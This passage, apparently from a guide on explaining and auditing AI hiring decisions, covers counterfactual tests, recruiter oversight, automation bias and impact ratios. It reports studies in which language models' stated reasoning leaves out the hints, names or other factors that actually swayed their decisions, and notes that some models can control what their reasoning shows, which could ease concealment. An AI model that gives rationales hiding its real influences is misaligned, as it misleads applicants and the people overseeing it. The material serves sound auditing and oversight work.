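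The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and different choices can reverse an individual's result. Suppose the vendor trains 20 versions that are equally well supported, and eight of them would pass her. Whatever the right decision is, at least eight of the 20 get it wrong. More generally:

Chance that a randomly chosen version is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that pass her, share that reject her)

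Here that is 40%. The calculation assumes that her data are correct and that the vendor has no good reason to prefer the version it sold. The figure doesn't explain her score, but it may matter more to her than any attribution because it shows that her rejection was close to arbitrary. It is also harder to produce, since few employers could train 20 versions of a vendor's product themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can already be read as giving people access to this kind of evidence, along with a limited number of queries, but their interpretation is not settled law.

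### Checking the reasons before sending them

An employer can check its reasons for one rejection in seven steps.

1. Ask the applicant to confirm the figures that the system recorded about her. Correct any mistakes and rescore her before explaining anything.
2. Reproduce her original score with the same version of the model and the same settings. If this isn't possible, any explanation may describe a different model.
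3. Choose the baseline and write down the reason for choosing it before looking at the attributions. Then repeat the calculation with a second reasonable baseline, and keep every factor that ranks near the top in either. For this applicant, that means experience, the career gap and the test mark.
4. Change each of those factors in her application, alone and in combination, and rescore it. Drop any reason that never moves the score. Also test the factors that would be awkward to defend and any that she asks about.
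5. Keep the altered applications realistic and submit them the way real applicants do, so that the software has no easy way to recognise a test.
6. Try the explanation method on a model whose workings are known, such as the points formula. If it blames an input that the model doesn't use, choose another method or change its settings.
7. Ask the vendor how often equally good versions of the model would have passed her. If the answer is anywhere near half, have a person reconsider the application instead of sending her a more detailed account of the score.

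## Explaining a decision when a language model reads the applications

An employer that uses a language model to assess applications can also ask it to justify each grade, and will get a fluent paragraph within seconds. The reasons a model writes for its own output, including any visible step-by-step reasoning, are its *stated rationale*. For the applicant with four years of experience, a test mark of 60 and a ten-month career gap, it might read:

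> Reject. The candidate has only four years of relevant experience, and her test result is modest for this role.

Every fact in the explanation is correct, and the employer could paste it into an email, but it might have little to do with why the model rejected her.

### How a reason can differ from the cause

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the prompt asks for a grade and then a reason, the model writes the grade first, so the written reason can't have caused it. If the grade is a rejection, the model continues the text with a reason for rejecting the candidate, and its training data contain many plausible ones.

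Asking the model for its reason before the grade helps, because the grade can then depend on the reason. But the grade still depends on the whole application, including details the reason leaves out.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may justify an answer it had already settled on. It may need to generate the text to do its calculations, even though the words describe something else. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that a human reader would miss. The first is the main worry in hiring, because most CVs contain enough material to write either a favourable or an unfavourable paragraph.

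### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they often plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful rationale would mention it. The usual measure is:

Faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

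In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration that a language model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically changed models' answers to difficult reasoning problems, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

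Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, using six kinds of hint, on *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Hints that had changed the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an employer shouldn't assume that a detailed explanation is accurate.

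Young then tested 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six similar kinds of hint. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The reasoning most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4%), and least often acknowledged a claim that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%).

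These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Young's most useful finding for employers is that the acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' step-by-step reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, according to a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An employer that keeps only the final answer may be throwing away the more informative part.

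Models also rationalise without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, though less often in models trained to reason.

Not all of the newest models give more faithful reasoning than earlier ones. Davies and Bearman reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in internal audits of its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Astra is also much better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which could make deliberate concealment easier. The developers use different tests, and none reports a full set, so an employer can't use these disclosures to rank products.

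### The same CV with a different name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a similar test to hiring. They took real information technology CVs, changed only the names and pronouns to signal the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

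In a simple version of the task, these instructions worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. The gap reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no.

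Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest differences were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, but reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company details and instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's careers page includes language about diversity, but deleting it made little difference.

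Removing names wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers replaced the names on the CVs with membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning, had changed its decision when the name changed, and again found no acknowledgement of either factor.

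Claude 4 Sonnet received the same CV, showing about 20 years in military and government IT, under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". It recommended interviewing Williams, citing transferable core skills, and rejected Baker, citing an "outdated resume format" and mostly government or military experience. Either rationale would look reasonable to a recruiter who hadn't seen the other.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such factors. A language model suggests attributes that might affect hiring decisions. The system then adds or removes each attribute across up to 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions and checks whether decisions shift consistently. If they do, it flags the attribute when the screening model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models tested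 favoured women without citing gender, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. One, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't ask for Spanish.

Models differ in how often their reasoning mentions the factors that influence them. GPT-4.1's ordinary reasoning mentioned one race-related attribute 6% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast's mentioned it 67.5% of the time. Grok's more frequent mentions make a problem easier to spot, but a model can mention someone's background and still be influenced by it. Many other influences, such as how near a candidate lived, did appear in the models' reasoning.

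### Editing the model's internal representations

Since instructions not to discriminate were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal activity. They recorded that activity while models read texts about people of different races and genders. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, a pattern of activity that varies with race or gender. They then moved every application to the midpoint along that direction:

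v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the model's activity at one point in its calculation, u is the direction, and v · u measures how far the activity lies along it. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is b, so if the groups average 2 and 6, b is 4. Applications that measure 5.5 and 2.5 would both move to 4, while everything unrelated to that direction stays the same.

This edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's college, even though the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented texts. Most models lost little general ability, although Gemma-3 12B scored 3.7 points lower on a test of general knowledge. That model also accepted 67.0% of candidates in the realistic setting after the edit, up from 53.5%, so an employer would have to recheck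 how many candidates it accepts.

Employers can use this method only if they or their vendors can modify the model while it runs, which rules out most hosted services. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Even where the edit works, it removes a known influence from the decision but doesn't make the model's rationale more faithful.

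### Writing style, layout and order

Some influences on a grade are unrelated to the applicant, such as whether the grading model wrote the CV. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before generative AI was common and had several models write their own versions, then judge them against the originals. After controlling for content quality, they found that major models had a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of their own versions. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent.

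In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used to screen them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

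Layout and wording can also affect a model's decisions. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates and presented each one's qualifications in five ways, including as ordinary prose, in AI-polished language and with the garbled layout that document software sometimes produces. Six small open models scored each CV separately. Changing the presentation altered the result of between 29% and 46% of comparisons between two candidates. Some of the pairs were equally qualified, so a tiny change in score could reverse their order. Larger models may be more consistent, but even the tested model that best identified the stronger candidates changed 29.6% of its decisions.

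If a model compares applicants directly, the order in which they are presented can affect the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four recent models pairs of CVs in which one was clearly stronger. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose it less than half the time when it came first. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to repeat the comparison with the candidates in different random orders. An employer can also have the model score each application separately.

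A rationale is unlikely to reveal any of these effects. If a model scores writing in its own style higher, its rationale will probably cite the candidate's clearly described achievements as a strength. That reason sounds relevant to the job, and the applicant can't tell that the same achievements in plainer words would have scored lower.

### What stated rationales are still good for

The strongest evidence in favour of stated rationales comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a description of an employee who might leave a company, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different profile, with and without seeing the explanation.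 The measure of improvement is:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 30%, the share of their mistakes that the explanation removes (0.06 ÷ 0.20). The actual gains ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanations were also slightly more useful than explanations of the same answer written by models from other families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

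This is consistent with the hint tests, because a rationale can identify the main factors in an ordinary case and still leave out an improper influence. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Full CVs are longer and messier than any of these profiles.

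Rationales can also expose misreadings. If a model writes that an applicant has two years of experience when she has four, she or a recruiter can see the mistake without knowing how the model works. But a rationale with no obvious mistake doesn't show that the model read the application correctly, because it may have overlooked a missing qualification. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from CVs and asked models to check for each one. MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%.

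A stated rationale is therefore a good source of possible reasons, which the employer still has to test.

### Repeating the run and changing one fact

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations screen CVs with general-purpose models they haven't adapted to the task. These employers may have no vendor to test the reasons on their behalf, but they can do so themselves with ordinary access to the model.

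1. Record the prompt, the scoring instructions (the *rubric*), the exact text the model received, the model version and settings, and the full output. If the model compared several applicants, record their order.
2. Run the unchanged application again, at least 20 times, and count how often the verdict changes.
3. Turn each stated reason into a prediction. If limited experience caused the rejection, more experience should raise the score.
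4. Change one fact at a time and run each version as often as the original. Include facts that the rationale doesn't mention, and changes of wording or layout that shouldn't matter.
5. Report only reasons whose predictions come true.

Repeating a run matters because a single result may be a fluke. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 choose relevant records for a literature review twice, using the same procedure. The overall results were very similar, but the two runs disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records. Explanations can also change from run to run, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful.

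The employer should collect a score as well as a verdict, because a change to a CV can affect the score without changing the verdict. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. Scores from different models aren't interchangeable. The cut-off that best matched each model's yes-or-no verdicts ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 63 would pass with only two of the four models.

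Suppose the language model scores the rejected applicant on a scale from 0 to 100, and the software rejects anyone who scores below 70. Under the rubric, the model should ignore career gaps. The employer runs five versions of her application 20 times each. When it changes her experience or test mark, it uses the values of its typical shortlisted applicant, because large changes are easier to detect. The results are invented.

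| Version of her application | Average score | Passes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 63 | 3 |
| Seven years of experience instead of four | 71 | 12 |
| Test mark of 75 instead of 60 | 64 | 4 |
| No career gap | 72 | 13 |
| Same facts in a different layout | 63 | 4 |

Her original application passes in 15% of runs, so her rejection was likely but partly a matter of luck. Two runs would disagree about one time in four (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). If she had passed in about half the runs, the employer would have had little basis for rejecting her.

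The model's stated reasons were experience and the test mark. The results support experience as a reason, because with 20 runs of each version, three more years raise her passes from three to 12. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. A much better test mark adds only one pass, and she would have needed about ten passes in total to make chance an unlikely explanation. The test mark could still have a smaller effect, but the employer would need more runs to find it.

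The largest change comes from removing the career gap, which the model was supposed to ignore under the rubric and never mentioned in its rationale. Before relying on this result, the employer should repeat it with new runs, because when many facts are tested, one is likely to seem to matter by chance. The employer should also check that removing the gap didn't change anything else. Extending one of her relevant jobs by ten months would have added experience, so it is better to move her earlier jobs later without changing their length. Such side effects are common. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the attributes their system proposed because the edited texts had changed something else too.

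If the result holds, the employer shouldn't send her the original rationale. A corrected version that cited only her experience would also mislead her, because it would omit a factor at least as important. The model broke the employer's own rule, so a person should reassess her application under the rubric, and the employer should check whether other applicants lost points for gaps. If the employer rewrites the prompt, it should test the model again, because the instructions in Karvonen and Marks's study worked in one setting and failed in another.

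Sometimes none of the model's stated reasons will hold up when checked. The employer then doesn't know why the model rejected the applicant, and should have someone decide the case afresh instead of giving the applicant the most plausible reason. If this happens often, the employer would do better to use the model only to extract facts and make the decision with a scorecard.

Even when the tests work, they reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to test, and they don't show whether a factor is fair to use. They also take 100 runs for this one applicant, so testing a pool of 10,000 would take a million. An employer could instead test the applications of people who ask for an explanation, plus a random sample of the rest, since many rejected applicants will never ask.

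## Giving recruiters and reviewers explanations they can use

Several of the laws described earlier rely on a person who can overrule the software. In the EU and Britain, an employer has fewer duties to explain if that person really makes the decision, and in Colorado the employer may need evidence that they did. In experiments, knowing why a model made a recommendation has usually helped people notice its mistakes less than expected, and some explanations have made people more likely to accept bad advice.

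### What people do with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people from an online panel a job description and five invented CVs, with four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified: two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. After one round without help, participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated these to control which race the advice favoured and how strongly.

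Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For well-paid jobs, they favoured white candidates about 90% of the time when the advice recommended only white candidates, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. Advice with a milder bias, copied from real language models, shifted participants' choices by almost exactly the size of that bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

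Most participants weren't professional recruiters, and because the candidates were so similar, following the advice didn't make their choices worse. But a real shortlist is full of near-ties, so a slight influence from the software could decide many of them.

Professionals follow AI advice less readily, though they are not obviously better at spotting discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, another third had advice from a model that used applicants' gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a model that used neither. Pluses and minuses on the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so people using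 the first model could see a plus for men and a minus for women. The researchers also warned these people that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed each model's advice in 55% of cases. Choosing at random within each pair would have matched the advice about half the time, so they followed it only slightly more often than chance. Even so, an explanation that made the discrimination visible didn't make them more likely to reject the advice.

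### How much explanations improve decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in earlier studies that found explanations helpful. The AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people defer to it raised their scores. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was more accurate still, at 87.0%.

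Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, which was better than either alone. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, people got 88%, a difference that could easily be chance.

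The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The explanation made the answer more persuasive either way. It did not cause this harm on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants, found similar results. People did better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small benefit may be overstated.

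### Why people don't check

One answer is that people are simply prone to trust machines. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh up the effort. In simplified form, a reviewer will check the AI's answer when:

Chance of finding a mistake × value of finding it > effort of checking

An explanation changes this calculation only if it makes checking take less effort than doing the whole task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

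On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route didn't measurably reduce *over-reliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. It did on large mazes, because following a highlighted line was much easier than solving the maze. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" was no better than giving no explanation, since people had to trace it themselves. In a small exploratory test, the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

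This is a problem when a language model writes a paragraph of reasons about an applicant. To check a claim such as "only four years of relevant experience", a recruiter has to go through the applicant's CV, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save. A recruiter with a long queue will tend to accept the paragraph without checking it.

### Showing evidence and uncertainty

The maze studies suggest giving the recruiter something quick to check. For the applicant with the ten-month gap, the screen could show:

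> Career gap recorded: 10 months. From her CV: "Left March 2023. Parental leave. Started current job January 2024."

A recruiter can confirm the dates in seconds and can see a reason for the gap that the score of 63 doesn't show. But software that selects the evidence can leave out information that would have changed the recruiter's mind. The whole application should be one click away, and the recruiter should open it before confirming a rejection.

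So far, the argument for this design rests mainly on studies that used mazes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, proposes testing it in hiring by comparing recruiters working alone, recruiters who see only a prediction, and recruiters who also see a rationale linked to evidence. The experiment would measure the quality of their decisions and whether they defer to the software more for some groups of applicants. A large employer could run a version of the experiment on old applications before choosing the design of the screen its recruiters will see.

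Bansal and colleagues' results also support showing uncertainty, but only if the figure reflects the model's accuracy. Their language model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy until they adjusted it using examples with known answers. Employers rarely have such examples, but they can at least show how often repeated runs give the same verdict. The applicant's original application passed in three of 20 runs, and "rejected in 17 of 20 runs" is more useful to a recruiter than "reject". It still doesn't show that the 17 rejections were right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

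Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI's doubtful answers, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. It is still sensible to show the best evidence on each side for an applicant near the pass mark, because a recruiter who sees only reasons for rejection has to find the reasons against it without help.

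### Judging before seeing the score

Another approach is to make the recruiter record a judgement before the score appears. Psychologists call designs that make people think before accepting advice *cognitive forcing*. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such designs, including a delay before the AI's explanation appeared, reduced reliance on both wrong and correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so recruiters' complaints aren't enough reason to abandon a design.

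Judging first also shows how much the software influenced the result. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order in a workplace experiment on labelling images. Workers made a first choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice, so the researchers could count how often workers adopted the advice. If a recruiter sees the score first, nobody can tell what the recruiter would have decided without it.

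The order in which recruiters see the screens achieves little if AI has already shaped everything on them. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters and found that they used generative AI to write job requirements, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews for hiring managers. Full transcripts existed, but one recruiter called it "very uncommon" for anyone to review them. A recruiter who reads an AI summary and scores it against an AI rubric hasn't formed an independent view, even if the final score is hidden. The first judgement should be based on the application itself, with names and photographs removed, and on criteria that a person has approved.

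This takes longer than confirming a score, so an employer may want to reserve it for applications near the pass mark and for people who challenge a rejection.

### How many applications one person can review

Even a well-designed screen can't make up for a lack of time. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database for people to contact about vacancies. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these searches. For each vacancy, recruiters saw an average of 106 CVs, mostly as short summaries in a list, and opened about 24. In busy periods, they were told to spend less time on each vacancy.

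A large applicant pool quickly uses up recruiters' time. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the software scores 7,000 of them below 70. If two recruiters can each spend six hours a day for 20 working days checking these rejections, they have 240 hours in total.

| Plan | Applications read | Minutes each | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every rejection in the time available | 7,000 | 2.1 | 240 |
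| Read every rejection with reasonable care | 7,000 | 6 | 700 |
| Read near misses and a random sample | 2,000 | 6 | 200 |

Two minutes might be enough to confirm that a nurse lacks a licence, but not to weigh a CV, a test and a career gap. The third plan covers all 1,500 applicants who scored from 60 to 69, including the applicant who scored 63, and 500 of the 5,500 who scored lower. It leaves 40 hours for people who ask for a review, enough for 160 requests at 15 minutes each.

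The random sample also reveals mistakes that no one would otherwise look for. If reviewers decide that 10 of the 500 should have passed, the best estimate is that the software wrongly rejected 110 of the 5,500, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 200. That could justify lowering the pass mark or changing the tool.

Nobody has read the other 5,000 applications, so those still count as automated rejections, with the legal duties that follow.

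### Training people to disagree

General training on bias probably isn't enough. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious racial associations made choices that went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. The effect varied with the type of job, and none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

Reviewers probably need more specific instructions. In interviews and workshops after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. An employer could tell its recruiters to overrule a score if the software misread a fact, the application contains relevant evidence the score doesn't reflect, or the score depends on something the criteria exclude. It should also tell them that they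 won't be marked down for missing a target because of the time this took. Recruiters whose bonuses depend only on how quickly they fill vacancies will rarely think checking is worth the effort.

Another option is for trainers to give recruiters old applications in which the software misread a date or missed a qualification, ask for their decisions, and then show them what they overlooked. There is little research on how well this works, as the title of *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests. Skills may also fade without use. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters who relied on AI, particularly junior ones, were losing their ability to assess candidates. Having each recruiter assess some applications without AI would keep those skills in use and provide a comparison with AI-assisted assessments.

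### What real review looks like in the records

Recruiters' own accounts are weak evidence of how carefully they review. One recruiter Surati and colleagues interviewed moved candidates approved by an AI agent to the next stage "almost blindly" and still felt in control. Another saw no need to double-check which candidates the filter had removed. The interviewees were a few volunteers, so the interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show that recruiters can sincerely say they are in control and be wrong.

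Employers have seldom recorded how recruiters reach their decisions. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, writes of those decisions: "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how." In *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules, Contestability asks for records made at the time that show what the reviewer considered. It also separates the factors behind the software's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. These belong in separate fields on the form, because recruiters will probably copy the software's factors into the employer's reasons if they can.

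| Record | Suggests real review | Suggests rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to read the material, and longer for difficult cases | A few seconds each, or hundreds of rejections confirmed together |
| Material opened | The CV, test answers or interview transcript | Only the score or an AI summary |
| Rate of disagreement | Some disagreement, with differences between jobs | None in hundreds of cases |
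| Pattern of disagreement | More near the pass mark and where the tool is known to be weak | Changes only for applicants whom someone senior has recommended |
| Written reasons | Facts about the applicant that the software didn't mention | The model's wording, or one sentence used for everyone |

Each sign is inconclusive on its own. A recruiter may open a document without reading it, or take only seconds to reject someone who lacks a compulsory licence. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the tool is good. Several signs together are harder to explain away, as when a recruiter confirms 300 rejections in an hour without opening a CV.

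Employers also shouldn't set a quota for overrides. Colorado counts decisions against the tool as evidence of real review, but those decisions can still be wrong. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms, in which managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average.

If recruiters judge first, the employer can calculate how often they give way:

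Switch rate = first judgements changed to match the software ÷ first judgements that differed from it

Suppose a recruiter's first judgement differs from the software's in 40 of 200 cases, and the recruiter switches to the software's judgement in 36 of those 40. This 90% switch rate could reflect deference, or the software might have been right each time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies this as a legal difficulty as well, because you need to know what the right decision was to say that a tool unduly influenced someone.

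An employer can get around this by planting mistakes. It mixes old or invented applications into the queue, some with a deliberate error in the software's reading, such as two years of experience when the CV shows four. It then counts how many of the wrong recommendations each recruiter accepts. A recruiter who accepts 14 out of 20 isn't much of a safeguard. The set also needs correct recommendations, because otherwise a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

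Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. For an employer, this would mean either giving reviewers more time and better evidence and then testing again, or treating the decision as automated.

### Whether human review adds human bias

Employers often buy screening software because they distrust their recruiters' judgement, so adding a recruiter could bring back the bias they were trying to remove. A meta-analysis cited in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) supports this concern. It covers 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers comparable applications from different groups. Black applicants were 0.68 times as likely to get a positive response as the comparison group, and disabled applicants were 0.59 times as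 likely. Women were slightly more likely than men to get one, at 1.04 times.

Reviewers can also reintroduce bias by overriding a fair tool. Before seeing any applicants, 60% of the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment said they preferred Germans and 51% said they preferred men. Advice from the model that left out gender and nationality reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

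AI could give recruiters new excuses to follow their instincts. The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues had grown suspicious of polished CVs, which they assumed AI had written, and one treated words in bold as a warning sign. Some fell back on "gut instinct" or on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture.

The Danish records give some reason for optimism. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which available women were listed for contact by the rate for men, so 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the recommendations and searched for themselves, and 0.85 for those who looked at the recommendations before searching. Women also did better as recruiters paid closer attention. Among recruiters working without the AI, the ratio was 0.69 for the CVs they saw in a list and 0.81 for the people they contacted.

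Kaya works for Jobindex. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so they may have used them for different kinds of job. They were also inviting people to apply, not rejecting them. But the screen hid names, photographs and gender, which probably made it harder for the recruiters to discriminate, and other employers can easily hide these details too.

A reviewer also has less room for bias when the task is narrow. Checking whether a gap lasted four months or ten requires far less personal judgment than deciding whether someone "feels right." Employers should require a job-related reason for every override, whether it advances or rejects a candidate, and compare overrides across groups. If recruiters override rejections for men with career gaps more often than for women with similar gaps, each reason may look sound on its own, and the disparity will show up only in the totals.

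## Testing for discrimination that explanations miss

The applicant who scored 63 lost five points for spending ten months out of work. The employer could accurately explain this to her, and give the same reason to everyone else with a long gap, without noticing that most of them were women. People often leave work to look after children or because they are ill, so a career gap can act as a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a characteristic the software isn't given, such as sex or disability.

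Tests on her application alone wouldn't reveal the pattern. The formula has no term for sex and gives a man with the same gap the same penalty, so the name-swapping tests that exposed bias in language models would show no difference here.

The gap also lowers her score by more than the five-point penalty. If she had spent those ten months in a relevant job, she would have avoided the penalty, gained 2.5 points for experience, and passed with 70.5. Deleting the penalty from the formula would remove only part of the gap's effect, because those months would still be missing from her years of experience.

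### Comparing the results for men and women

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for one vacancy, and the formula shortlists 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The *impact ratio* divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often:

Impact ratio = (24 ÷ 200) ÷ (40 ÷ 200) = 12% ÷ 20% = 0.60

Under the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from US federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The formula would have had to shortlist 32 women to reach 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

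The ratio doesn't show whether chance could explain the difference. For that, the employer can calculate a *z-score*, which divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that such differences typically vary by chance. Overall, the formula shortlisted 16% of applicants, so:

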